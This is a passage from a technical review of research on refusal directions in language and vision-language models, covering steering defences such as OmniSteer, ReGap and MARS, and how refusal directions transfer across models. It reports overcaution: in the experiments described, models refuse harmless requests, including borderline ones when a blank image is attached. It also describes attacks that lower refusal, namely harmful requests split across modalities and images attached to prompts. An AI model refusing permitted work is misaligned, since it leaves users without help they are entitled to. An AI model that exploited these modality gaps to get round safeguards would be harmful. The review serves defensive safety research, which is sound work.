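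In all three models, as drift increased, separability fell and the models answered a larger share of harmful requests. Image-only inputs drifted furthest in the researchers' plot of MiniCPM-o-4.5. The shared-direction explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that drift causes the failures. Each format occupies its own range of drift, so comparing low drift with high drift largely means comparing formats, which also differ in how hard they are to interpret.

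### Requests divided between two modalities

Wang and colleagues found a similar loss of separation using the other common contrast, between harmful and harmless requests. They converted the AdvBench requests into 11 formats. Some formats put the whole request in one modality, while others split it across two or three, so the model had to combine them to understand it. The refusal rate was about 97% for single-modality requests and below 80% for split ones. For split requests, it was about 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and about 50% in MiniCPM-o-2.6.

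Wang and colleagues then tracked the refusal signal through the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on a scale where the average harmless text request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Harmful requests in a single modality stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Requests divided across modalities reached about 0.95 at layer 12, dropped sharply, and recovered only to about 0.7. They call this mid-layer dissolution.

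To find out what had changed, they computed a separate difference in means for each format and compared it with the one from text. For text combined with images, sound or video, the cosines were 0.73 to 0.86, and the vectors were only 0.45 to 0.72 times as long as the text vector. The length matters because it is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one. Along the text direction, the gap between these two averages, as a fraction of the gap for text, is

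(length ratio) × (cosine)

For divided requests this is at most 0.62 (0.72 × 0.86) and could be as low as 0.33. For requests shown entirely as an image it is 0.89. Wang and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variation in signal strength to length and 9.8% to direction. The exact percentages are weak evidence because they come from a handful of formats in one model, but the shrinkage is large. Comparing only cosines, or normalising every direction to unit length, would miss most of it.

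The cause of the shrinkage is less certain. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to the interaction between modalities, but only their multimodal formats split the request. A model might also refuse less often if the request were split between two passages of text. None of their 11 formats tests this, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of combining modalities from the effect of splitting the request.

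Steering gives further evidence that the text direction is still usable. Adding a small multiple of it in three middle layers raised refusals of harmful divided requests from 78.9% to 91.9%, while the model still accepted 93.7% of harmless requests, down only from 95.2%. A vector combining the refusal directions of all modalities gave almost the same results, 92.4% and 93.7%. At five times the strength, both vectors made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Wang and colleagues therefore developed OmniSteer, which trains small networks to choose the strength for each input. It raised average refusal success across three models from 69.9% to 91.2%.

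### What correcting the drift restores

Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether the drift causes the failures by subtracting it. They replaced each activation h with h − λg, where g is the drift and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because g is perpendicular to the refusal direction r, this does not move the activation toward refusal at the layer where it is applied. Even so, models generally answered fewer harmful requests as λ increased, and in Qwen3-Omni the refused and answered requests became easier to separate again. Small corrections sometimes improved performance on ordinary tasks, but large ones harmed it.

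The gain must arise in later layers. Guo and colleagues measured how much an early correction increased the refusal coordinate later in the model, an effect they call self-rectification. This increase was much larger for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. Part of it could be mechanical, because a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction in one layer may not be perpendicular to it in the next. But every input has the same vector subtracted, so that part would be the same for all of them. The difference between harmful and harmless inputs must come from how the later layers process them, which suggests that the model can still detect harm in the corrected activations.

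Guo and colleagues used this difference to build a defence called ReGap. It applies a small trial correction, measures the self-rectification, and then applies a stronger correction to inputs where the self-rectification was large. The table compares ReGap with adding the text refusal direction to every input. Attack success is the share of harmful Omni-SafetyBench requests that the model answered, counting only requests it understood. OmniBench tests ordinary reasoning about images and sound.

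| Model | Attack success: no defence / ReGap / refusal steering | OmniBench accuracy: no defence / ReGap / refusal steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 65.7% / 20.8% / 3.3% | 32.4% / 34.8% / 15.0% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.1% / 27.8% / 19.0% | 47.8% / 49.2% / 30.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 54.5% / 27.5% / 25.5% | 48.8% / 49.6% / 35.6% |

Refusal steering blocked more harmful requests but badly damaged ordinary performance. ReGap avoided that damage, though its benefit was uneven. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, it reduced the attack success rate from 86.4% to 30.6% for images but only from 72.6% to 63.0% for video.

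These results give limited evidence about the cause, for two reasons. First, the comparisons do not include a random vector of the same length as g, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the activations. Yin and colleagues' random control had no effect in LLaVA-1.5, which makes this less likely for images, but it tested a different vector and model. Second, one of ReGap's published settings is hard to reconcile with its results. For audio in MiniCPM-o-4.5, the correction strength is 0.00 for inputs that respond strongly, a group that includes 99% of harmful inputs. The correction should not affect those inputs, yet attack success for spoken requests fell from 57.6% to 14.2%.

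### Re-centring and the MARS defence

D'Incà and colleagues tested whether they could steer models along the text direction without making them refuse harmless images. They first amplified each activation's existing component along the refusal direction. In most layers, this made three vision-language models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction did transfer to images. But it also caused many false refusals. Steering at layer 10 made Gemma-3-4B refuse 96.4% of safe images.

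The false refusals occurred because activations for safe and unsafe images both lay well toward the refusal side. Something common to images in general pointed along the text direction and hid the smaller difference between safe and unsafe ones. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this common part by averaging the activations for images of random colours, μ(neutral), and subtracted it:

c = h − μ(neutral)

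After this re-centring, unsafe images moved toward the refused text prompts and safe images toward the accepted ones.

Their defence, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), uses the re-centred activation to decide whether to steer. If c · r is negative or zero, it leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it adds a step along the unit refusal direction r:

h′ = h + d r

Here d is the distance from c to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text prompts and one for refused ones. D'Incà and colleagues call the region within this distance a trust region, because a longer step might take the activation outside the range that the text examples cover. The size of c · r cancels out of the calculation, so an input barely on the refusal side can receive as large a step as one far into it. Accurate re-centring is therefore very important.

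MARS steers at one layer, which it selects mainly using text. It chooses the layer by adding three scores: the cosine between refusal directions from two different sets of prompts, the accuracy with which the layer classifies new prompts as safe or unsafe, and the margin by which safe prompts fall on the correct side of the boundary. The first score tests whether the direction is stable across prompt sources, like the tests in the previous section. The table shows results for models asked to caption safe and unsafe images, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

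| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

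These results extend the evidence for a shared direction beyond harmful words, because the images were not simply pictures of written requests. The gap between safe and unsafe images also makes it unlikely that MARS merely disturbs the model, since that should affect both. Without re-centring, the share of safe images refused rose to 99.2% in Molmo2 and 63.9% in InternVL3.5. Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128, so a few images are enough to estimate the common part.

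Transfer to video was less consistent. On harmful videos paired with harmless text, MARS raised refusals from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method that steers the language decoder may give too little weight to the image when the reason to refuse is visual.

### When attaching an image is enough to change refusal

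Image activations have a part in common, and even a blank image can change how a model behaves. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models three sets of harmless text requests, with and without a blank white image. For borderline requests, which sound harmful but are not, the image raised refusals from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Refusals of plainly neutral requests did not change in Claude or GPT-4o mini but rose by 13 percentage points in Gemini.

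The effect was absent in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, where the changes were small and not statistically significant. Qwen3-VL-8B showed an increase of about 30 points in each of three separate runs. The researchers ran that model themselves without any moderation system, so the effect can come from the model itself and not from a filter around it. In two models, the blank image weakened safety instead. Pixtral-12B went from answering 48% of harmful requests to answering 81%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's share rose by 39 points.

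In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding a blank image raised the refusal rate from 54% to 86%, while adding irrelevant text of about the same length (roughly 2,300 tokens) left it at 54%, so longer input does not explain the increase. The refusal rate also depended on image details unrelated to the request. It was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

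A change in activations after someone attaches a harmful image is therefore not necessarily a response to the harm. The total change has two parts:

h(text + image) − h(text) = [h(text + blank) − h(text)] + [h(text + image) − h(text + blank)]

The first bracket is the effect of attaching any image, and the second is the effect of what this image shows. Modality drift and the image-conditioning shift both combine these effects, whereas MARS's re-centring removes an estimate of what images have in common. To isolate the response to harm, a researcher also needs a harmless picture for comparison, because the second bracket includes every difference from a blank image. All the images should be the same size, because size alone can have a large effect.

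Zhang and colleagues did not measure activations, so their experiment does not show whether the attachment effect acts through the refusal direction. If it does, the first bracketed term should point toward refusal in Qwen3-VL-8B and away from it in Pixtral-12B.

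## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction controlled refusal in each of their models, but they studied refusals of harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that leave out necessary information, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. If one mechanism controls all these refusals, the directions found from different kinds of refusal should be nearly identical, and removing one should stop every kind. If each kind has its own mechanism, the directions should be close to perpendicular, and removing one should stop only that kind.

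### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested these predictions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using eleven categories of prompts from four benchmarks. Seven categories concern safety or inappropriate content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are "humanising" questions that treat the model as a person; incomplete requests; indeterminate questions with no definite answer; and unsupported requests such as transcribing audio. For each category, they subtracted the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that called for refusal.

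The 55 pairwise cosines in Gemma range from −0.06 to 0.92 and average 0.55. The average is 0.71 among the seven safety categories, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling error cannot explain the low values, because repeated estimates of the same category's direction nearly always had cosines above 0.95 with each other.

The researchers then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Without steering, the model refused half of each group. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones, whichever direction was used. The researchers conclude that the directions all act as a single control for refusal.

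However, any differences between directions would be hard to see when nearly every rate is close to 100%. The table gives Gemma's refusals of benign prompts at two lower strengths. It also gives the most common reason for refusing among 25 harmful prompts per direction, using a language model to classify the reasons.

| Category used to find the direction | Cosine with the general safety direction | Benign prompts refused (α = 30 / α = 60) | Most common reason given |
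|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 38% / 47% | Unclear request (76%) |
| Humanising questions | 0.23 | 38% / 66% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 38% / 69% | Lack of ability (100%) |
| Indeterminate questions | 0.31 | 40% / 71% | Lack of ability (92%) |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 82% / 100% | Safety (100%) |
| XSTest unsafe prompts | 0.63 | 65% / 96% | Safety (60%) |
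| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 60% / 99% | Safety (100%) |
| CoCoNot safety prompts | 0.66 | 56% / 96% | Safety (56%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 65% / 100% | Safety (72%) |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 66% / 100% | Safety (88%) |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 1.00 | 59% / 99% | Safety (100%) |

The four directions least similar to the general safety direction caused clearly fewer refusals at both steering strengths. Within the safety group, similarity did not predict the effect, since the advice direction had the lowest cosine similarity but caused the most refusals at α = 30. The absolute rates call for some caution because the refusal rate for benign prompts at α = 10 was only 20 to 29%, well below the stated starting rate of 50%. The paper does not explain why weak steering toward refusal would reduce refusals.

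The other models also had exceptions. Steering Qwen along the incomplete-request direction left its refusal rates at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for benign ones, so there was no net increase.

The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the unsupported-request direction replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. Steering along the general safety direction instead produced the reply that stealing is illegal and immoral. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason given for refusing, even with the humanising direction.

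These styles might reflect the topics of the prompts used to find each direction. To test this, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping their topics, then computed new directions. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals increased the number of such refusals by only 4 to 7, and the other two rewrites had no positive effect. The evidence that the directions reflect reasons for refusing rather than topics therefore comes mainly from one of six comparisons.

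### How distinct directions can share a component

The two readings can both be partly right. Suppose each refusal direction puts half its squared length on a common axis u and half on an axis of its own, wᵢ, which is perpendicular to u and to every other category's axis:

rᵢ = √½ u + √½ wᵢ

Any two different directions then have a cosine of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. Steering 100 units along either one moves the activation about 71 units along u and 71 units along that direction's own wᵢ. If movement along u triggers refusal and movement along wᵢ affects the wording, steering along any of the directions will cause refusals, but in different styles.

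Ablation should give less uniform results than steering. If a direction has a cosine of c with u, steering along it moves the activation along u in proportion to c. Ablating it from an activation that lies along u removes only a fraction c² of the component along u, or 9% when c = 0.3. A researcher can compensate for a small c by steering harder, but repeating the ablation has no effect.

One ablation experiment fits this account well. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested 47 previously refused prompts in each category. Afterwards, Gemma refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety category, but 34 to 45% in the other four. If all refusals used one direction, refusal rates should have fallen equally in every category, whereas independent mechanisms should have left the rates outside the safety categories almost unchanged.

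In a second experiment, whose results are harder to explain, the researchers ablated each of the eleven directions in turn and tested refused prompts from all the categories. In Gemma, ablating ten of the eleven directions removed 4% of refusals or less in each case. A shared component can explain why ablating the hate-speech direction has little effect on refusals of incomplete requests, but not why it removed fewer than 1% of refusals across all the safety categories, including hate speech. Adding a direction can therefore cause refusal even when the model can refuse without it.

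The paper also reports that a direction from a mixture of all the categories removed 70 to 87% of refusals, and presents this as evidence of a shared core. But its appendix gives averages of only 27 to 46% for such mixtures. The higher figures match those for directions from other selections of prompts, one of which came from a single dataset. The choice of prompts may therefore matter more than whether they cover every category.

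The angles are also weak evidence for a shared refusal mechanism. Ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of benign prompts, which alone could produce cosines of about 0.5 between otherwise unrelated categories. The average cosine between the two groups is 0.42, which is no higher than that. The steering results are better evidence because they show that most of the directions can cause refusal.

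Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering along the average of the top ten features raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, as the original directions had. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

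They also found that all eleven categories shared 893 of their top 1,000 features at Gemma's layer 20. They conclude that refusals share a core of common features and that a smaller set of specialised ones accounts for differences in style. But few features are active on any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many whose scores are tied at zero. If the ranking breaks ties the same way every time, those features will appear in every list even if they have nothing to do with refusal. Without a comparison with unrelated sets of prompts, the overlap can't show how large the core is.

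The evidence favours a partly shared refusal mechanism, but it does not show that there is only one common axis. Joad and colleagues cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which several independent directions mediate refusal, forming "concept cones".

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Refusal could also involve several directions, with one for detecting that a request is harmful and another for determining the response. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the chat template. The average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1 in Llama-2-7B. But in Llama-3-8B, steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of them at the best layer, compared with 100%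 for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should therefore give the answer that sounds like agreement. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm.

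The researchers steered different tokens with each direction, so part of the contrast could come from where they intervened. They applied the harmfulness direction only before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had little effect on the earlier tokens. That weak effect fits the idea that the model decides to refuse after reading the request.

Harmfulness directions also varied more by topic than refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.60 with those for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. In Joad and colleagues' study, the refusal directions for the four SorryBench categories (hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and advice) had an average cosine of 0.81 with one another. A single direction therefore summarises how a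 model refuses harmful requests reasonably well, but it works less well once other reasons for refusing are included.

The distinction is useful for defence, because a monitor can check whether the model recognises a request as harmful even when the model fails to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues' monitor detected 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But it generalised poorly to ToxicChat, a different set of user messages, where it detected 34% of unsafe inputs, compared with 47% for Llama Guard.

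Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated recognition from refusal by comparing a model's normal activations with its activations when the attention components most responsible for refusal were switched off. Write N for the average difference between harmful and benign prompts in the normal model, and M for the same difference with those components off. Their two directions are approximately

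recognition: M

execution: N − M

Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to find the directions instead of subtracting averages, but the classifiers are meant to capture these same differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two directions began near −0.9 in early layers and approached chance level in deep ones. They interpret the early values as a reflex that links recognition to refusal.

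The negative values may instead come from how the directions are constructed, because the execution direction, N − M, subtracts the difference M that defines recognition. The cosine between M and N − M would be about −0.71 even if N and M were orthogonal and equal in length.

In steering tests, Wu and colleagues added the recognition direction while the models answered 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about how to silence someone. Qwen interpreted 96% of the prompts as harmful and Mistral 74%, and both refused in more than 93% of those cases. Llama interpreted 42% as harmful, but refused in fewer than 10% of those cases and usually continued with a warning. Recognition therefore usually led to refusal in Qwen and Mistral but rarely in Llama, even though the recognition and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in the deep layers of all three models. The angle between two directions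 within one layer does not show whether later layers turn one signal into the other.

*SafeDepth* (2026), which presents a method for varying how much computation a model spends on each token, shows that detecting harm in a model's activations does not always predict whether its answer will be safe. A classifier at layer 16 strongly identified certain prompts as harmful, yet changing one later computation decision switched the final answer between safe and unsafe. In a separate test, copying the activation at the last input token from a harmful request into a benign one changed how the model framed its refusal, but the model still addressed the benign task. A refusal tendency can therefore transfer without the request that produced it.

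### Refusing when an image does not contain the answer

A multimodal model may also decline a harmless question because the image does not show enough to answer it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of refusal in three models, using 900 such questions about 176 images from the MoHoBench benchmark. Some questions depended on missing context or a false premise, while others were subjective or too vague. Without added instructions, InternVL3-2B declined only 14% of the questions, InternVL3-8B 27% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 35%.

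Suresh and colleagues used a separate set of 5,000 examples to find the direction. They averaged the final-token activations for questions the model naturally refused and subtracted the average for questions it naturally answered. Both groups contained benign questions that the image could not answer, and they matched the groups by question type. The resulting direction should therefore reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than differences in harmfulness or in whether the image contained the answer. They chose the layer and steering strength using another 250 examples and kept both settings fixed during testing.

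Each model was tested under seven conditions. One had no added instruction, and the other six used an instruction to refuse when visual evidence was lacking, to refuse only harmful requests, or to refuse anything the model should not answer, placed either before or after the question. Steering increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 20 of them. The same direction thus worked under different instructions, although telling the model to refuse when evidence was lacking had a larger effect, of 19 to 45 points.

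Two controls support the choice of direction. The first was a random vector of equal length. For the second, the researchers shuffled the "refused" and "answered" labels within each question type and recomputed the direction. This preserved the mix of questions but broke the link with the model's behaviour. Neither control clearly increased refusals, and the real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than the controls did. However, the researchers tested only one control vector of each kind per model, under only two of the seven conditions.

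Steering did not make the models refuse everything, since each model still described the image in all 704 of its tests. Accuracy on 650 questions from MMMU, the college-level image benchmark, changed by less than half a point, and the confidence intervals for the change included zero. But asking for a description is an easy test of selectivity, and specific questions about details the image does show would be a harder one.

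The direction did not represent only missing evidence either. Depending on the model and condition, 43 to 82% of the new refusals cited insufficient evidence, and most of the rest gave no clear reason. Safety-based refusals were rare. Steering also made the models answer some questions they had previously refused, amounting to 2 to 5% of all questions. Without added instructions, the effect was smallest for subjective questions, at 1.6 to 2.6 points, even though an image cannot settle them. These results suggest that the direction affects how readily a model declines, but that the model may still fail to identify the reason to decline.

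The controls do not include a direction for refusing harmful requests (a safety direction), so the study cannot show whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. A researcher could compute the visual and safety directions from separate sets of answered questions, subtract the visual direction's component along the safety direction, and steer with the remainder at the same strength. If the remainder still caused refusals, the model would have more than one way to trigger refusal. If only the subtracted component caused them, the two kinds of refusal would share a trigger despite having different directions.

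## How do refusal directions differ between model families?

A direction that works in one model family may fail in another. The reason is hard to identify because studies of different families usually also differ in their prompts, layers and steering strengths. Yin and colleagues kept these the same in an audit of five vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. They tested each model at layers about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the decoder, for a total of 15 combinations of model and layer.

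### The image-conditioning shift in five models

The attacks came from four published collections and covered eleven settings. For each model, Yin and colleagues kept only the requests that it refused as plain text. They then measured how far a harmless image moved the activation for each request x:

Δ(x) = h(x with image) − h(x)

They scaled each of these differences to unit length and averaged them to get a single direction u, the image-conditioning shift. The defence subtracts this direction when an attack image is attached:

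h′ = h − ‖Δ(x)‖ u

They found u from half of the requests and tested it on the other half, which had 47 to 65 requests per combination. For each request, all the vectors they subtracted had the same length, so differences in the results reflect the choice of direction.

The shift was very consistent within each model. At every layer, each request's shift had a positive cosine with the average. The average shift for attack images had a cosine of 0.75 to 0.99 with the average shift for harmless images. The shift therefore mostly reflects the presence of an image rather than its content, which explains how a vector computed from harmless images can help against attacks.

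Yin and colleagues conclude that attack images differ from harmless ones in how far they move activations along this shared direction, but their classifier results do not support this well. Position along the direction distinguished the two kinds of image with an average score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used the whole activation averaged 0.99, even after the researchers had removed the shared direction, so most of the information about whether an image is an attack must lie outside that direction.

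Subtracting the shift still changed behaviour in LLaVA-1.5-7B and other models. The table shows the percentage-point increase in refusals for all 15 combinations.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6 | 46 | 69 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6 | 28 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 23 | 62 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6 | 52 | 79 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29 | 69 | 70 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations, the shift raised refusals clearly more than a random vector of equal length did. After correction for 15 comparisons, the number falls to 11, and the four combinations that fail this stricter test are all at early layers. So in every model, the effect depends on the direction of the shift, provided the researcher intervenes at a late enough layer.

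These figures come from matching stock refusal phrases. When a language model judges the replies instead, the average gain shrinks from 41 points to 8. The judge classed 81 to 95% of the untreated replies as refusals, compared with 11 to 32% by phrase matching, and the two methods agreed on only 43% of replies. Much of the gain may come from evasive replies turning into explicit refusals. The judge's scores are also of little use for comparing families, because no model could gain more than 19 points.

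### A different best defence for each model

Yin and colleagues compared the image-conditioning shift with three alternatives. The first subtracts a refusal direction computed from text alone. The second subtracts the attack residual, which is the average shift for attack images minus the average shift for harmless ones. The third adds an instruction to ignore the image, without changing the activations. The table gives the percentage-point increase in phrase-matched refusals, averaged over each model's three layers. For the third method, it uses the emphatic version of the instruction.

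| Model | Image shift | Text refusal direction | Attack residual | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20 | 6 | 30 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 | 14 | 28 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 19 | 44 | 27 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47 | 36 | 18 | 57 |

The two LLaVA models show similar patterns, but the two Qwen models, which differ in size and generation, do not. The attack residual was the best defence in Qwen2-VL-2B and the worst in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so no single recommendation about using it would suit both.

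The image shift is not the most effective defence in any row, but Yin and colleagues recommend it for Pixtral, and as one of two options for LLaVA, because they also consider the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about images. The evidence on accuracy is thin. In Pixtral, the instruction reduced correct answers by 4 out of 98 on questions about Chinese culture, while the image shift caused no loss. The ranking reversed on a larger set of 190 English questions, where the instruction caused no loss and the image shift reduced correct answers by up to 5.

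The published accuracy figures for the image shift and the text refusal direction are identical in all 15 combinations on both tests, even though the two vectors had different effects on refusal. The researchers may have used one vector for both measurements or copied one column into the other. Either way, the figures cannot support the paper's claim that only the image shift leaves accuracy unharmed.

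The size of the gains is also uncertain. The image shift's average gain was 41 points in the main test but 22 in the run that compared the defences. In LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, refusals reached 62% in the main test and 35% in the comparison run. The paper's explanation is that the comparison run mixed in the prompts used to compute the vector, but that would normally make a defence look better. In a test on 40 prompts, refusals rose from 33% at normal strength to 73% at double strength, so the ranking of defences at one strength may not hold at another.

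The audit names two of its vectors after published defences, but neither vector matches the defence it is named after. It uses the text refusal direction to represent CMRM, which Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. CMRM contrasts a text request with the same request plus a meaningless image, so it is much closer to the image-conditioning shift. It also intervenes at every layer rather than one. Liu and colleagues reported that CMRM cut unsafe replies from 62% to 3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although all three models they tested used Vicuna decoders.

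The attack residual stands in for ShiftDC, a defence from *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025). ShiftDC replaces the image with a caption, measures the resulting change in activation, and removes only the part of that change that lies along a safety direction found from text. When the attack was an image of written instructions, ShiftDC lowered the rate of harmful answers by 27 to 30 points in all five models tested, including Qwen-VL-7B. The study has no random control and relies on refusal keywords, but the similar reductions suggest that one procedure can work across families if it computes a new vector for each model and input.

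### The overlap with the text refusal direction

Yin and colleagues also report that the image-conditioning shift has a positive cosine with the text refusal direction in all 15 combinations, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 with a mean of 0.35. The meaning of "positive" depends on the order of subtraction, which the paper does not state, but we can infer it from the defence results. Subtracting the text direction made models refuse more often, so the direction must point from refusal toward compliance.

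A refusal direction normally points the other way, from the average activation for answered requests to the average for refused ones. With that convention, the average cosine is −0.35, which means attaching an image moves activations partly away from refusal.

The paper gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000 that all 15 signs would agree by chance. This calculation treats the 15 combinations of model and layer as independent, but three layers of one model share most of their computation. If each model counts once, the probability that all five signs match by chance is 1 in 16, which still ignores the common lineage of the two LLaVA models and of the two Qwen models. The cosines within these five models are too large to be coincidences, but it is less certain how far the pattern extends to other families.

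The sign of the shift does not reliably predict behaviour either. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B answer more harmful requests, which is consistent with a shift away from refusal. They did not find this effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although its shift also points away from refusal. The audit used ordinary harmless images rather than blank ones, which might explain the mismatch.

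The overlap also doesn't explain why subtracting the image shift works. Because the cosine has a magnitude of 0.35, subtracting 10 units of the image shift moves an activation only 3.5 units toward refusal, while subtracting 10 units of the text direction moves it the full 10. Yet subtracting the image shift was the better defence on average, with a gain of 22 points against 17. In LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, it gained 19 points, while subtracting the text direction had no effect. Subtracting the rest of the image shift must therefore help too, perhaps by returning activations to the region that text normally occupies.

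Zou, Kang and colleagues had made a similar comparison before Yin and colleagues, who present theirs as the first of its kind. Zou's team computed a direction from unsafe to safe text requests, which also points away from refusal, and compared it with the change in activations when an image replaced its caption. The cosine between the two was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed. They sorted the attacks by outcome before averaging, so the result shows that the angle and the outcome are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

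### Why directions do not transfer between models

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have 5,120-dimensional residual streams, so a vector from one has the right number of dimensions to be used in the other. Yin and colleagues compared the two models' image-conditioning shifts at three depths and found cosines of 0.007 to 0.038. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.011.

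They then tried each model's vector as a defence in the other. Pixtral's own vector raised its refusals from 15% to 75% at the middle layer, while LLaVA's vector lowered them to 10%. Pixtral's vector left LLaVA's refusals at 40%, but this is a weak test because LLaVA's own vector raised refusals by only one to three prompts out of 20.

The paper describes the shift as "strongly architecture-specific". The advice that follows, to compute a new vector for each model, is sound. But separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so the near-zero cosines do not show that the two models represent images or refusal differently.

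To see why, take a model and rotate its residual stream with a matrix Q. Adjust the weights so that each layer undoes the rotation when it reads the stream and reapplies it when it writes. The rotated model gives exactly the same replies as the original. Every direction a has become Qa, and the cosine between any two directions within the model is unchanged:

(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b

But the cosine between a and Qa can take any value from −1 to 1. In two dimensions, if refusal is (1, 0) and fear is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is still 0.6, but the new refusal direction is perpendicular to the old one, so steering the rotated model along the old direction would not move it along its new refusal direction. In 5,120 dimensions, a random rotation makes nearly every direction almost perpendicular to its original, so a model would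 fail this transfer test against a rotated copy of itself.

Comparisons between separately trained models need quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the angles between several directions within each model. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* gives the three angles between the persona vector, the refusal direction and an "assistant axis", a direction for the model's general identity as an assistant, at layer 20 of a Llama model and a Qwen model. The cosine between refusal and the assistant axis was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, and the cosine between the persona vector and the axis was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. All three pairs have the same sign in both models, and the angles differ by less than 6 degrees. This agreement is only mildly informative, because all the pairs are fairly close to perpendicular, as unrelated directions would be. Researchers can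 also fit an alignment map from one model's activation space to the other's before comparing directions.

### Similar activation patterns, different effective directions

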